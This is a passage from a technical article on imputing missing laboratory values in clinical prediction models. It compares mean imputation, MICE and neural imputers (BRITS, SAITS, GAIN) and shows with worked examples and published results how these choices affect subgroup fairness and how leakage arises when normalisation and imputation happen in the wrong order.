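The line predicts a lactate of 1.1 for patient 2 and 0.5 for patient 5, both of whom had low heart rates and survived. These are probably better estimates than the training mean of 3.0. For patient 7, whose heart rate was close to the average, the line predicts 2.8, and the true value was 6.0. No regression on heart rate could have found that. MICE would then add random variation with a standard deviation of roughly 0.8, so some draws for patient 5 would fall below zero, which is impossible for lactate. Software often avoids this by borrowing a recorded value from a patient with a similar prediction. (Four patients are of course far too few for a real regression.)

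The first of MICE's two assumptions is that the data are missing at random (MAR). Azad and Kukar (2025) find that researchers have mostly validated imputation methods on data missing completely at random (MCAR) or MAR. They describe methods for data missing not at random (MNAR) as limited in scope and seldom used in practice.

MICE also assumes that the regression has the right form, and that assumption can fail for one group even when the data are MAR. Suppose the dataset has no medication column and older patients often take beta blockers, which slow the heart, so their heart rates are low for their lactate levels. A regression that predicts lactate from heart rate and is fitted mostly to younger patients would then impute lactate values that are too low for the older ones.

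Adding the patient's group to the regression gives a variant that Jeanselme and colleagues call Group MICE. Statisticians often recommend adding informative columns because this makes the MAR assumption more plausible. But in an ordinary linear regression, the group column only shifts the imputed values by a fixed amount. If lactate rises more steeply with heart rate in one group than in another, the developer needs an interaction term or a separate regression for each group, and a small group may have too few measurements for either.

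Reconstruction error, the average squared distance between imputed and true values, can make MICE look worse than it is. If a correct regression leaves an error variance of *s*², filling each gap with the regression's prediction gives an average squared error of *s*², while filling it with a random draw around that prediction, as in MICE, gives 2*s*². The draws are further from individual patients' true values on average, but they preserve the spread of the column, whereas filling in the predictions would make lactate look less variable than it is.

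The later work in Jeanselme's slides adds hot-deck imputation, which copies the missing value from the patient whose recorded values are most similar. This method requires an assumption similar to MAR. When clinicians have tested few members of a minority, the most similar tested patient will often belong to the majority.

### When the group mean has the larger error

In the 2023 revision of their paper, Jeanselme and colleagues worked out when the group mean gives a larger reconstruction error than the population mean. Take a single variable in a single patient group. Let *μ*_obs be the mean of the group's recorded values, *μ*_mis the mean of its missing values and *V* the variance of its missing values. Filling every gap with some constant *c* gives an average squared error of

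E[(*c* − *x*)² | missing] = (*c* − *μ*_mis)² + *V*.

The developer's choice of the constant *c* affects only its distance from the mean of the missing values. It cannot reduce *V*, which reflects how much those values differ from one another.

With the group mean, *c* = *μ*_obs, and the distance is *B* = *μ*_obs − *μ*_mis. This distance depends on how strongly being observed correlates with the value itself. Let *m* be the mask and *α* the observation rate. The group's overall mean is *αμ*_obs + (1 − *α*)*μ*_mis, so the covariance between mask and value is

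Cov(*m*, *x*) = E[*mx*] − E[*m*]E[*x*] = *αμ*_obs − *α*(*αμ*_obs + (1 − *α*)*μ*_mis) = *α*(1 − *α*)(*μ*_obs − *μ*_mis).

A covariance is also the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. The mask has a standard deviation of √(*α*(1 − *α*)). If *σ* is the standard deviation of all the group's true values, recorded or not, and *ρ* is the correlation between being observed and the value, then Cov(*m*, *x*) = *ρσ*√(*α*(1 − *α*)). Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by *α*(1 − *α*) gives

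*B* = *ρσ* / √(*α*(1 − *α*)).

The group-mean error is therefore *B*² + *V*. If whether a value is observed does not correlate with the value itself, *ρ* and *B* are zero and the error equals *V*.

For the population mean, let *μ*_pop be the mean of all recorded values and let *D* = *μ*_obs − *μ*_pop be the difference between the group's recorded mean and the population's. The distance from the population mean to the mean of the missing values is *μ*_pop − *μ*_mis = *B* − *D*, so the error is (*B* − *D*)² + *V*. (The paper defines *B* with the opposite sign, which leaves the errors unchanged.)

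The group mean is worse when *B*² > (*B* − *D*)², which simplifies to *D*² < 2*BD*. This holds when *B* and *D* have the same sign and *B* is more than half the size of *D*, meaning that the group's missing values are on average closer to the population mean than to the group's recorded mean. That can easily happen when clinicians test mainly the sickest members of a group, because the recorded mean then describes those members while the missing values belong to healthier ones.

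The developer can calculate *D* from the recorded values, but *B* depends on *ρ* and *σ*, which both involve the missing values. The recorded data alone therefore cannot show which mean is better. The answer changes when the untested patients' average is halfway between the two means, so the developer can ask clinicians whether that average is probably above or below the midpoint. Testing a random sample of the untested patients would give firmer evidence, but this is rarely possible with old records.

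### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has 90 majority patients and 10 minority patients. Clinicians test every majority patient, and their mean lactate is 2.0. Of the minority patients, five have a true lactate of 4.0 and five have 1.0. Clinicians test four of those with 4.0 and one of those with 1.0.

The minority's recorded mean is (4 × 4.0 + 1.0) / 5 = 3.4, and the population's is (90 × 2.0 + 17.0) / 95 = 2.07. The missing values are one 4.0 and four 1.0s, with a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 1.44. Imputing the minority's recorded mean, which is 1.8 above the mean of the missing values, gives a mean squared error of 1.8² + 1.44 = 4.68. Imputing the population mean, which is 0.47 above it, gives an error of 0.47² + 1.44 = 1.66.

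The formula for *B* gives the same distance. Half the minority patients have a recorded value, so *α* = 0.5, and their true values have a standard deviation of 1.5. The correlation between being tested and the value is 0.6, so the distance is 0.6 × 1.5 / 0.5 = 1.8.

If the values had been missing at random within the minority, the recorded and missing values would both have had an expected mean of 2.5 and a variance of 2.25. The group mean would then have had an error of 2.25, slightly lower than the population mean's 2.47.

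In practice the developer has only the five recorded minority values. The table below holds these at four 4.0s and one 1.0 and varies the five unmeasured values. The last column uses 2.74, halfway between the population mean and the group mean.

| True values of the five untested patients | Mean | Error with normal value (1.0) | Error with population mean (2.07) | Error with group mean (3.4) | Error with midpoint (2.74) |
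| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One 4.0, four 1.0s | 1.6 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 4.68 | 2.73 |
| Two 4.0s, three 1.0s | 2.2 | 3.60 | 2.18 | 3.60 | 2.45 |
| Three 4.0s, two 1.0s | 2.8 | 5.40 | 2.69 | 2.52 | 2.16 |
| Four 4.0s, one 1.0 | 3.4 | 7.20 | 3.20 | 1.44 | 1.88 |

All four rows would produce the same file. The population mean has a lower error than the group mean in the first two rows and a higher error in the last two. The midpoint avoids the largest errors, so a developer who doesn't know why the minority's values are missing might reasonably choose something like it. The normal value is good only when almost all untested patients are healthy.

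The formulas also assume the recorded means are exact, so they understate the error of filling with the group mean when the group is small. If five measurements are a random sample from a large group with a variance of 2.25, their mean has a sampling variance of 2.25 / 5 = 0.45. That adds 0.45 to the expected error, more than the group mean's advantage of 0.22 when values were missing at random. The group would need about ten measurements before its own mean became the better fill.

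A lower reconstruction error does not guarantee a smaller subgroup gap. Suppose the hospital flags anyone with a lactate above 3.0, and the five minority patients with a true lactate of 4.0 are the ones who later deteriorate. With the actual missing values from the example, filling the gaps with the population mean leaves all five untested patients unflagged, so the hospital misses one of the five who deteriorate, a false negative rate (FNR) of 20%. Filling with the group mean has nearly three times the reconstruction error, but it flags all five untested patients, which lowers the FNR to 0% and produces four false alarms.

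### Results on simulated patients

Jeanselme and colleagues tested how imputation affects predictions by simulating patients whose missing values they knew. In the 2023 revision, each simulation had 100,000 majority patients and 1,000 minority patients. Every patient had two measurements, and the condition to be predicted showed up differently in the two groups. They removed some values of the second measurement according to one of the three scenarios, filled the gaps with each strategy and trained a logistic regression on the result, repeating the process 100 times. Their 2022 version used the same ratio between the groups but a tenth of the patients, which left about 20 minority patients in each test set.

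Under S1, the strategies gave similar overall AUCs, but the AUC for the minority was 0.679 with the population mean and 0.872 with the group mean. A developer who looked only at overall performance would have had no reason to prefer either mean. If the condition is equally common in both groups, about 98% of the patient pairs that determine the overall AUC contain only majority patients.

A plausible explanation is that the population mean is close to the majority's average, so untested minority patients receive a value that is unusual for their group. This separates them from tested patients in the group, whatever their true condition, and the regression then ranks minority patients partly by whether they had the test. The group mean instead places untested patients in the middle of their own group. Jeanselme and colleagues note more generally that each strategy changes the distribution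 of the inputs, so the regression gives the measurements different weights.

In the 2022 simulations, Group MICE raised the minority's AUC by about 0.1 over ordinary MICE under S1, but it did worse than ordinary MICE under S2, where guidelines developed on the majority determine who gets a test. The difference under S3 was inconclusive. Jeanselme and colleagues suggest that an extra column can add noise to the imputation, which would affect a small group most. Adding missing indicators also helped under one scenario and harmed the minority under another, for reasons explained in a later section.

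These simulations show that the same strategy can help a group under one pattern of missingness and harm it under another. They cannot establish how often this happens in hospitals, because the researchers chose how the condition would appear in each group, and a different choice could have reversed some rankings.

### Results on intensive care patients

The real-data study used the 36,296 MIMIC-III patients and 67 laboratory tests described earlier. All the patients had survived their first day in intensive care, and the task was to predict who would die in the following seven days. The predictor was again a logistic regression, not a deep network.

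In the 2023 revision, the AUC for all patients was 0.745 with the population mean, 0.736 with MICE and 0.785 with MICE plus missing indicators. The test set contained a few hundred deaths at most, so each AUC has a standard error of at least about 0.014, and the population mean and MICE are effectively tied. The improvement from adding indicators is larger. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) also found that indicators generally did better than other strategies for predicting bloodstream infections caused by central venous lines.

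To compare groups, the researchers calculated each group's FNR with priority care for the 30% of patients at highest predicted risk:

| Imputation | FNR, Black patients | FNR, other patients | Subgroup gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population mean | 27.1% | 36.6% | −9.5 points |
| Group mean | 45.8% | 35.0% | +10.8 points |

The model missed a smaller share of deaths among Black patients than among other patients with population-mean imputation, but a larger share with group-mean imputation. Switching to the group mean raised the false negative rate by 18.7 points for Black patients and lowered it by 1.6 points for other patients. If an auditor had tested only one pipeline, their conclusion about which group the model served worse would have depended on which one they tested.

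The figures in the table are less reliable than they look, because few Black patients in the test set died. The test set had about 3,630 patients. If 6.5% were Black, as in the MIMIC-III sample that Shi and colleagues studied, and they died at the 11.5% rate of all adult admissions in MIMIC-III, there would have been about 27 deaths. The true number is probably lower, since the study counted only deaths within a week. With 27 deaths, the rise in the FNR for Black patients from 27.1% to 45.8% corresponds to about five patients, and each of those two rates has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Neither gap on its own would then be clearly different from zero. The change between strategies is somewhat better evidence, because both models made predictions for the same patients, but another random split of the data could produce a much smaller change.

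Jeanselme's slides describe a later version of the study with 37,917 patients. It still uses logistic regression and again concludes that no single imputation strategy is best in all settings. It also offers developers a framework for choosing a strategy.

### What changes with a deep network

A logistic regression gives lactate a single weight, so an error in the fill value shifts the patient's score by that error times the weight. A deep network that detects a constant fill, as the first section described, can instead learn the average risk of the patients who have it. The accuracy of the fill value would then matter less than it does for a regression.

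The network needs enough examples to learn this, and a small group has few. Imputing the population mean also gives untested patients from every group the same value. If untested minority patients die more often than untested majority patients, the network can learn this difference only when other inputs reveal each patient's group. Imputing group means gives each group its own recognisable fill value, which lets the network distinguish the groups but also makes its predictions depend on group membership. MICE draws look like real measurements, so the network cannot easily distinguish the two without a mask.

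A much larger comparison supports the view that results from one type of model may not carry over to another. *Still More Shades of Null* (Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 29,736 pipelines and found no single best imputation approach for all types of missingness. The trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and stability depended on the missingness scenario, the imputation method and the architecture of the predictive model. Developers should therefore compare imputation strategies on the network they plan to deploy, even though a regression would be much quicker to train.

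Imputation strategies differ greatly in how much computation they require. Mean imputation takes one pass through the data and requires training one network. If MICE produces 10 completed datasets, the approach used by Jeanselme and colleagues requires training 10 networks. Some developers instead train a single network on all 10 datasets, keeping every version of a patient in the same training or test split. They can still average the network's predictions over several imputed versions of each new patient's record. A wide spread in those predictions means that the patient's predicted risk depends heavily on values nobody measured.

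## Imputing with deep learning models

MICE estimates each missing value with a regression, usually a linear one. A neural imputer uses a network instead, which can learn curved relationships, interactions between variables and changes over time without the developer specifying them. Because the true values of the missing data are unknown, developers train the network to predict values that clinicians did record.

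### Learning from hidden values

Du, Cote and Liu (2022), in *SAITS*, describe the procedure in its clearest form. They hide 20% of the recorded values in each training batch at random, give the network the rest together with the mask, and compare its estimates with the hidden values. The loss is

Σ *I*·|*x̂* − *x*| / Σ *I*,

where *x̂* is the estimate, *x* the true value, and *I* is 1 for a deliberately hidden value and 0 everywhere else. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. The trained network then fills the real gaps, and the recorded values stay as they were.

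Hiding some known values during training matters because a network can otherwise learn to copy its input. Du and colleagues trained a transformer, a network built on the attention mechanism described below, only to reproduce values it could see. It did this very accurately, but its error on missing values rose from the start of training because the loss did not penalise errors on those values.

Researchers typically evaluate imputers by hiding 10% of the recorded values in the test data and reporting the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the estimated and true values. They usually calculate it on z-scores, so an MAE of 0.2 means the estimates are off by an average of 0.2 standard deviations.

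### BRITS, a recurrent imputer

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *BRITS*, use a recurrent network, which carries forward a hidden state *h*, a list of numbers that summarises the record so far. Each time step *t* has four stages:

1. The network predicts every measurement from the previous hidden state: *x̂*ₜ = *W* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*, where *W* and *b* are learned weights.
2. It compares the predictions with the recorded values and adds the errors to the loss. Missing values add nothing.
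3. It fills the gaps with its predictions and keeps the recorded values.
4. It updates the hidden state from the completed input and the mask, after shrinking the old state by a factor that falls as the time since the last measurement grows.

BRITS predicts each recorded value before receiving it, so it can train without hiding any values. Training also indirectly corrects the filled-in values to some extent. If clinicians measured lactate at hours 1 and 8, the estimates for hours 2 to 7 influence the prediction for hour 8, so an error in that prediction changes how the network fills the earlier hours.

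The full model also estimates each variable from the other variables at the same hour, and learns how to weight the two estimates. It runs a second network backwards through the record, penalises disagreement between the two directions and averages their estimates. The backward pass uses later readings, so it has the same restriction as linear interpolation.

On 4,000 PhysioNet 2012 records with 78% of values missing, BRITS had an MAE of 0.281, compared with 0.634 for MICE and 0.720 for mean imputation. Cao and colleagues also trained BRITS to impute values and predict death in hospital at the same time, and it predicted death with an AUC of 0.850.

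### SAITS, an attention imputer

SAITS processes all the hours at once. For each hour, an attention layer calculates weights for the other hours and uses them to combine those hours' contents. A diagonal mask sets each hour's weight on itself to zero, so the estimate for that hour must come from the other hours.

SAITS has two such blocks. The first fills the gaps, and the second re-estimates the values from the completed record. A learned weight then combines the two sets of estimates. The training loss adds the error on deliberately hidden values to the error on visible ones. In tests on 11,988 PhysioNet 2012 patients, Du and colleagues measured a mean absolute error of 0.186 for SAITS, 0.256 for BRITS, 0.726 for median imputation and 0.862 for carrying the last observation forward.

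### GAIN, a generative imputer

*GAIN* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2018) trains two networks against each other. The generator receives the recorded values, the mask and random noise in place of the missing values, and outputs a complete record. The discriminator receives this record and estimates the probability that each value was recorded rather than imputed. Training rewards the discriminator for classifying values correctly and the generator for causing errors. The discriminator also receives a hint that gives the true status of every value but one. Without the hint, several different generators could do equally well in training, and some would be wrong.

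A further loss trains the generator to reproduce the observed values. *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods for Missing Covariates* (2026) explains that this loss uses only those values. New random noise gives new imputed values, so GAIN can produce several completed datasets, as MICE does.

Yoon and colleagues' proof that the generator learns the correct distribution applies only to data missing completely at random (MCAR). When data are missing not at random (MNAR), adversarial training can move the generator away from the correct distribution. Suppose untested patients have lower lactate than tested patients with otherwise identical records. If the generator produced the true values, the discriminator could identify imputed cells more easily, and the generator's loss would rise. Training therefore favours values that resemble those of tested patients.

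### What the score leaves out

Researchers train and score all three designs on measured values. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have the same recorded history. Clinicians measured lactate in 600 of them, and those values have a mean of 3.0 and a variance of 1.0. The other 400 looked well, and their true lactate has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.25. The table compares two imputers by squared error.

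| Imputer | Error on hidden values of tested patients | Error for untested patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fills in 3.0 | 1.00 | 3.49 |
| Fills in 1.2 | 4.24 | 0.25 |

The usual evaluation would select the first imputer, whose error for the patients who need imputation is 14 times as large. Training on more patients or with a larger network would not help, because imputing 3.0 already minimises the loss. The score would be a fair guide if the data were missing at random (MAR).

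Comparing scores by group does not solve this problem. If clinicians test women only when they look very ill but test men routinely, the imputed values will be much too high for untested women and about right for untested men. The error on hidden values could still be the same for both sexes.

Hiding values at random also makes the task easier than imputing values that are really missing. Every hidden lactate value comes from a patient who had at least one lactate test, and the network's input often includes that patient's other readings. The lactate score therefore excludes patients who never had the test.

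Du and colleagues assume MCAR, "as is standard in most of literature", and suggest hiding values according to the real pattern if the developer knows it. *Curriculum-Aware Interpolate-then-Refine* (2026) partly does this by also testing imputers with clinically extreme values deleted. This test is harder, but the researcher still has to guess which values are missing in practice.

### Why the majority dominates the loss

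Like the population mean, the loss weights each group by its number of measurements. Suppose 900 majority patients have 20 readings each and 100 minority patients have 10 each, for totals of 18,000 and 1,000 readings. If a change to the network lowers the average error by 0.02 for the majority and raises it by 0.30 for the minority, the majority's total error falls by 360 and the minority's rises by 300. Training would keep the change because the overall loss falls.

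Such a conflict arises only if the groups need different estimates and the network cannot fit both, for instance because nothing in its input identifies the group or because it has too few minority examples. Developers usually use the same kind of average to decide when to stop training and which settings to use, so those choices also favour the majority. Frequently measured variables dominate the average in the same way. In the PhysioNet 2012 data, a low overall MAE mostly reflects vital signs and other hourly measurements, and the error for a rare blood test could be several times higher.

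### Five imputers compared by sex

Muniz and colleagues compared imputation errors by sex in their 2025 study of PhysioNet 2012. They tested SAITS, BRITS, MRNN (a recurrent network), USGAN (an adversarial model) and GPVAE (a variational autoencoder, which compresses each record into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them). They hid 10% of the values completely at random.

For cholesterol, SAITS had an MAE of 1.35 for women (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.92) and 0.83 for men (0.55 to 1.11). The difference of 0.52 has a standard error of about 0.32, so it could be due to chance. The intervals are wide because clinicians rarely measure cholesterol in intensive care. With the missing rates corrected for the denominator mistake described earlier, the test set contained only about 90 cholesterol readings for women and 110 for men. Hiding a tenth of them gave roughly ten values per sex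 for calculating the error.

SAITS imputed the thousands of hidden urine output values less accurately for men, with an MAE of 0.37 (0.35 to 0.39), than for women, with 0.31 (0.29 to 0.33). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may only mean that men's urine output varies more and is harder to predict.

Muniz and colleagues conclude that accuracy and fairness trade off. They measured fairness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all errors are equal and approaches 1 when a few values account for almost all of the error. SAITS had the lowest MAE but a high Gini coefficient, and MRNN had the highest MAE and the lowest Gini coefficient.

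The Gini coefficient does not show unfairness between groups, because it is calculated across all hidden entries regardless of which patients they belong to. Uniformly poor estimates can also score well. Suppose one imputer makes errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 on four patients, and another makes an error of 1.0 on each. The second gets a perfect Gini coefficient of 0, compared with 0.5 for the first, even though its error is larger for every patient.

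The Gini coefficient equals the average difference between two randomly chosen errors, divided by twice the mean error. A high MAE therefore lowers it automatically. Multiplying the published Gini coefficient by twice the MAE recovers the average difference itself:

| Imputer | MAE | Gini coefficient | Average difference between two errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAITS | 0.241 | 0.615 | 0.30 |
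| BRITS | 0.270 | 0.639 | 0.35 |
| USGAN | 0.276 | 0.576 | 0.32 |
| GPVAE | 0.452 | 0.507 | 0.46 |
| MRNN | 0.672 | 0.439 | 0.59 |

In absolute terms, MRNN's errors are about twice as unequal as those of SAITS, and the apparent trade-off disappears. MRNN was not clearly fairer between the sexes either. Its gap for cholesterol was 0.46, close to the 0.52 for SAITS, and its gap for AST, a liver enzyme, was 0.19, compared with 0.06 for SAITS.

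The imputers may also have been undertrained. Muniz and colleagues allowed at most 10 passes through the data, and their errors for SAITS and MRNN were higher than the 0.186 and 0.533 that Du and colleagues obtained on the same collection. Muniz and colleagues also did not train a model to predict any outcome from the imputed data, so we cannot tell from their study whether the differences in imputation would have affected patients' predicted risks.

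Other work suggests that imputers can perform differently across patient groups, but the evidence is limited. *Representation Learning of Lab Values via Masked AutoEncoders* (2025) reports that a neural imputer for laboratory values performed differently across racial groups, and attributes this partly to unequal access to care. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) reviews a 2021 study in which Zhang and Long tested seven imputers, including GAIN and a second adversarial network. They found severe unfairness in the values imputed by all seven, but the review objects that they never defined "severe" and that more accurate imputation does not necessarily make predictions fairer.

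### When better imputation improves prediction

In theory, accurate imputation is unnecessary if the predictor is flexible enough and has unlimited data. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) prove in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* that such a predictor reaches the best performance possible with the recorded data for almost every way of filling the gaps. The result holds for MCAR, MAR and MNAR data.

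A network can recognise when missing values have been filled with a constant and learn a separate rule for those patients. The proof extends this to methods that calculate each fill from the recorded values. Records completed this way follow a formula that fully measured records almost never match exactly, so a flexible enough predictor can learn to recognise them too.

A predictor may need separate rules for measured and imputed values even when the imputed values are as accurate as possible. Suppose the risk of death is 2% for patients with lactate below 4.0 and 40% for the rest, and an untested patient's record implies an 80% chance of a lactate of 2.0 and a 20% chance of 6.0. The best single estimate is the mean, 2.8. A patient with a measured lactate of 2.8 has a 2% risk, but the untested patient's risk is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 9.6%. The predictor therefore has to treat an imputed 2.8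 differently from a measured one, and such abrupt changes in predicted risk are hard to learn.

With realistic amounts of data, better imputation improves prediction a little. Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, hid 20% or 50% of the values in 19 general-purpose datasets completely at random. They combined four imputers, none of them neural, with a basic neural network, an attention network and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. They measured both imputation and prediction by *R*², the share of variance explained. Prediction *R*² usually rose by no more than a tenth of the gain in imputation *R*². For XGBoost, switching from the worst imputer to the best raised imputation *R*² by 0.3 but prediction *R*² by only about 0.0075.

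The basic network benefited most from better imputation, so improving imputation is more worthwhile for developers using a simple network than for those using a stronger model. The benefits were smaller with MNAR data. Without missing indicators, better imputation made XGBoost and the attention network slightly worse on average, probably because mean imputation reveals which values were missing.

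The SAITS experiments show the same pattern in intensive care data. Du and colleagues trained the same recurrent classifier on each imputed version of PhysioNet 2012 to predict death in hospital:

| Imputation | MAE | AUC for death in hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 0.726 | 0.834 |
| MRNN | 0.533 | 0.822 |
| BRITS | 0.256 | 0.835 |
| SAITS | 0.186 | 0.848 |

SAITS reduced the imputation error by almost three-quarters compared with median imputation, but raised the AUC by only 0.014. MRNN also imputed more accurately than the median, but led to worse predictions. SAITS improved the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) more, from 46% to 51%. AUPRC summarises what share of flagged patients have the outcome as the threshold varies, and is more informative than AUC when the outcome is rare.

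In an extreme case from *Curriculum-Aware Interpolate-then-Refine*, a network predicted death in hospital from arterial pressure alone, and every method of filling the deleted readings gave results indistinguishable from those with the true readings. Interpolation scored slightly higher than the true readings, with an AUC of 0.692 against 0.679, perhaps because it smoothed out noise. Arterial pressure alone predicts death poorly, so there was little performance to lose.

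*The impact of imputation quality on machine learning classifiers* (Shadbahr, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) compared mean imputation, MICE, GAIN, a tree-based imputer and a variational autoencoder, each combined with five classifiers. On 7,214 MIMIC-III patients with 14 variables, the usual measures of imputation error had almost no correlation with the AUC for survival. Measures of how well the imputed data reproduced the overall distribution correlated better with it. MICE had the largest errors on individual values but matched the distribution best, as expected from a method that uses random draws.

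Imputers with neural components could give quite different values when the researchers repeated the imputation, so a subgroup gap that an audit finds in a single run may not be reproducible. Some classifiers trained on poorly imputed data predicted well but attached importance to the wrong variables, which would mislead anyone trying to explain a prediction. According to *Evaluating the Cyclical Hybrid Imputation Technique (CHIT) under MCAR, MAR, and MNAR*, the researchers did not test the MNAR case.

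### Why small groups get no guarantee

The theorem by Le Morvan and colleagues assumes unlimited data, and they warn that learning the best predictor may require a very large number of patients. With *d* variables there are up to 2^*d* patterns of missing values, and each may need its own rule. For 67 laboratory tests, that is up to about 10²⁰ patterns. A network handles this by applying what it learns from one pattern to similar ones, and most of what it learns comes from patients in the majority.

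Even a single rule is hard to learn from a small group. If 8% of untested patients die, the standard error of the estimated risk is 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 untested majority patients, but 1.9 points with 200 untested minority patients, of whom only about 16 died. A network will probably overfit if it fits those deaths closely, but if it ignores them it will apply the majority's risk to the minority.

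Unlimited data would not guarantee equal performance either, because the theorem concerns the best prediction from the available record, and a record with fewer tests contains less information. In the experiments by Shadbahr and colleagues, the share of values missing from the test data affected performance more than the choice of imputer or classifier did. If that also holds between groups, patients with fewer recorded values will get less accurate predictions whichever imputer the developer picks.

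The averages in these studies could also hide a large effect on a small group, as the overall AUC did in the simulations described earlier. Developers should therefore not take "diminishing returns" to mean that the choice of imputer is harmless. They need to compare predictions for each group, which the main results of the benchmarks above do not include.

### Absent diagnosis codes

Developers sometimes impute values without choosing a method. They commonly represent diagnoses as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each code in the patient's record. A 0 can mean that the patient doesn't have the disease, that nobody diagnosed it, or that another provider recorded it. The model receives the same 0 in each case, which amounts to filling every gap with "no disease". A mask doesn't help, because nobody knows which zeros are gaps.

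Coding unrecorded diagnoses as 0 can affect groups differently. Suppose 20% of the patients in each of two groups have diabetes, but it is recorded for 90% of the diabetic patients in the first group and only 60% in the second. Of every 100 patients in the first group, 82 have a 0, and 2 of them have diabetes (2.4%). In the second group, 88 have a 0, and 8 of them have diabetes (9.1%). Patients with the same input of 0 are therefore almost four times as likely to have diabetes in the second group as in the first.

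Han, Nassar and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Unknown Missingness in Sparse Electronic Health Records*, trained a network to find diagnosis codes recorded as 0 that should be 1. They used 993 codes and 445,345 patients who appeared in two sources of records with different coding practices. The network received the sparser record and learned to predict a more complete one, with extra weight on codes missing from the sparser record. It never changes a 1, and it changes a 0 only if the predicted probability exceeds a threshold learned for that code.

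The average AUPRC for recovering the complete codes rose from 51.9% with the original record to 65.5%. Outcome predictions again improved much less, by around 0.5%, though the gain for hospital readmission was statistically significant. Treating every 0 as missing and applying a conventional imputer often gave worse predictions than using the original record.

A second data source can only reveal diagnoses that a clinician has made. Han and colleagues could recover a diabetes code that one organisation had and the other lacked, but a patient with undiagnosed diabetes has a 0 in both organisations' records. The network learns to treat that patient as healthy, and such patients are probably most common in groups with poor access to care.

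## Normalising the values

Missing values also affect how recorded values are normalised, because the mean and standard deviation depend on who was tested. In the first section's invented table, patient 8 had a measured lactate of 2.0 and a z-score of −1. If clinicians had also tested patients 2 and 5 and found 1.0 in both, the training mean would have been 2.33 instead of 3.0 and the standard deviation 1.37 instead of 1.0. Patient 8's z-score would then have been −0.24 for the same measured lactate.

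This is mostly harmless when every patient's values go through the same formula. A unit in a network's first layer multiplies its input by a weight *w* and adds a constant *b*, and

*w*·(*x* − *μ*)/*σ* + *b* = (*w*/*σ*)·*x* + (*b* − *wμ*/*σ*).

With suitable weights, the model can therefore make the same predictions for any *μ* and *σ*, though training may take longer to reach those weights. Scaling is more likely to cause bias when different patients' values are scaled with different formulas, when the pipeline cuts off extreme values, or when the number used to fill in missing values has an unintended meaning on the new scale.

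### The order of the steps

A safe pipeline has five steps:

1. Split the patients into training, validation and test sets, keeping all of a patient's stays in the same set.
2. Convert each column to a single unit, turn codes such as −1 into blanks, and build the mask.
3. Calculate each column's mean and standard deviation from the recorded values of the training patients, and store them.
4. Scale everyone's recorded values with the stored numbers, including those of test patients and, later, new patients.
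5. Fit the imputation method on the scaled training data and use it unchanged to fill everyone's gaps.

*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) describes a similar sequence for 181 laboratory and vital sign variables from MIMIC-III. The researchers fitted the scaling on the training data and applied the same scaling to the held-out patients. They filled gaps by carrying earlier values forward. *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (2026) also applied the statistics from the MIMIC-III training patients, unchanged, to patients in eICU, a separate database of intensive care stays at many US hospitals.

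A study of lung complications after spine surgery, *Development and External Validation of an Explainable Machine-Learning Model*, followed the rule for scaling but not for imputation. The researchers scaled the external hospital's patients with the development cohort's statistics, but ran MICE separately within the external cohort to limit leakage. A hospital that uses the model on one new patient at a time has no cohort on which to fit MICE, so the model may perform differently there than reported.

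### What leaks when the order is wrong

If the developer calculates the mean and standard deviation before splitting the data, the test patients influence the model's inputs. With a large dataset and a random split, the effect is tiny. The MIMIC-III study by Jeanselme and colleagues had about 29,000 training patients and 3,600 test patients. At that size, including the test patients would typically move the mean of a fully recorded column by 0.002 standard deviations.

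The leak is much larger when the reference consists of a few values. A value included in the mean and standard deviation used to scale it can lie at most √(*n* − 1) standard deviations from that mean, where *n* is the number of values. If a developer scales the lactate results of five test patients from a small group by the mean and standard deviation of those five results, none can have a z-score above 2, however high it is.

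Scaling can also leak future information into a model's inputs. Suppose a model predicts deterioration at hour 6, and the developer scales each patient's lactate by the mean and standard deviation of that patient's whole stay. A patient with readings of 2.0 at hour 6 and 8.0 at hour 40 gets a z-score of −1 at hour 6. Another patient, with 2.0 at hour 6 and 1.0 at hour 40, gets +1. Their hour 6 inputs differ only because the scaling used readings from hour 40. Azam and Singh (2025), in *When Validation Fails*, list contaminated preprocessing among the known causes of inflated results in healthcare machine learning, alongside inputs derived from the outcome and information from later times.

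### Filling gaps before scaling

A zero means different things before and after scaling. After z-scoring, it is the training mean, so filling gaps with zero amounts to population-mean imputation. Before z-scoring, it is often an impossible measurement, such as a heart rate of 0 in a living patient. Min-max scaling maps the lowest training value to 0, which is a healthy result for lactate but the worst one for oxygen saturation.

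Filling gaps with the observed mean before calculating the standard deviation makes the standard deviation smaller. Suppose a hospital recorded lactate for a share *p* of its *n* patients, with mean *x̄* and standard deviation *s*. Filling the gaps with *x̄* leaves the mean unchanged and adds nothing to the sum of squared deviations, which stays at *pns*². Dividing this sum by all *n* patients instead of the *pn* tested ones gives a variance of *ps*², so the standard deviation falls to √*p*·*s*.

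This happened in the first section's table, where the standard deviation of lactate fell from 1.22 for the four recorded values to √(4/6) × 1.22 = 1.0 for the filled-in column.

The standard deviation falls to 0.45 of its original value when 20% of values are observed, and to 0.89 when 80% are. If two hospitals with these observation rates each fill and scale their own data, the same lactate value would have a z-score twice as large at the hospital with 20% observed. The table below assumes that the tested patients at both hospitals have a mean lactate of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0.

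| Procedure | z-score of a lactate of 4.0, 20% tested | z-score of a lactate of 4.0, 80% tested | z-score of an untested patient, 20% tested | z-score of an untested patient, 80% tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculate statistics from recorded values, then fill with 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
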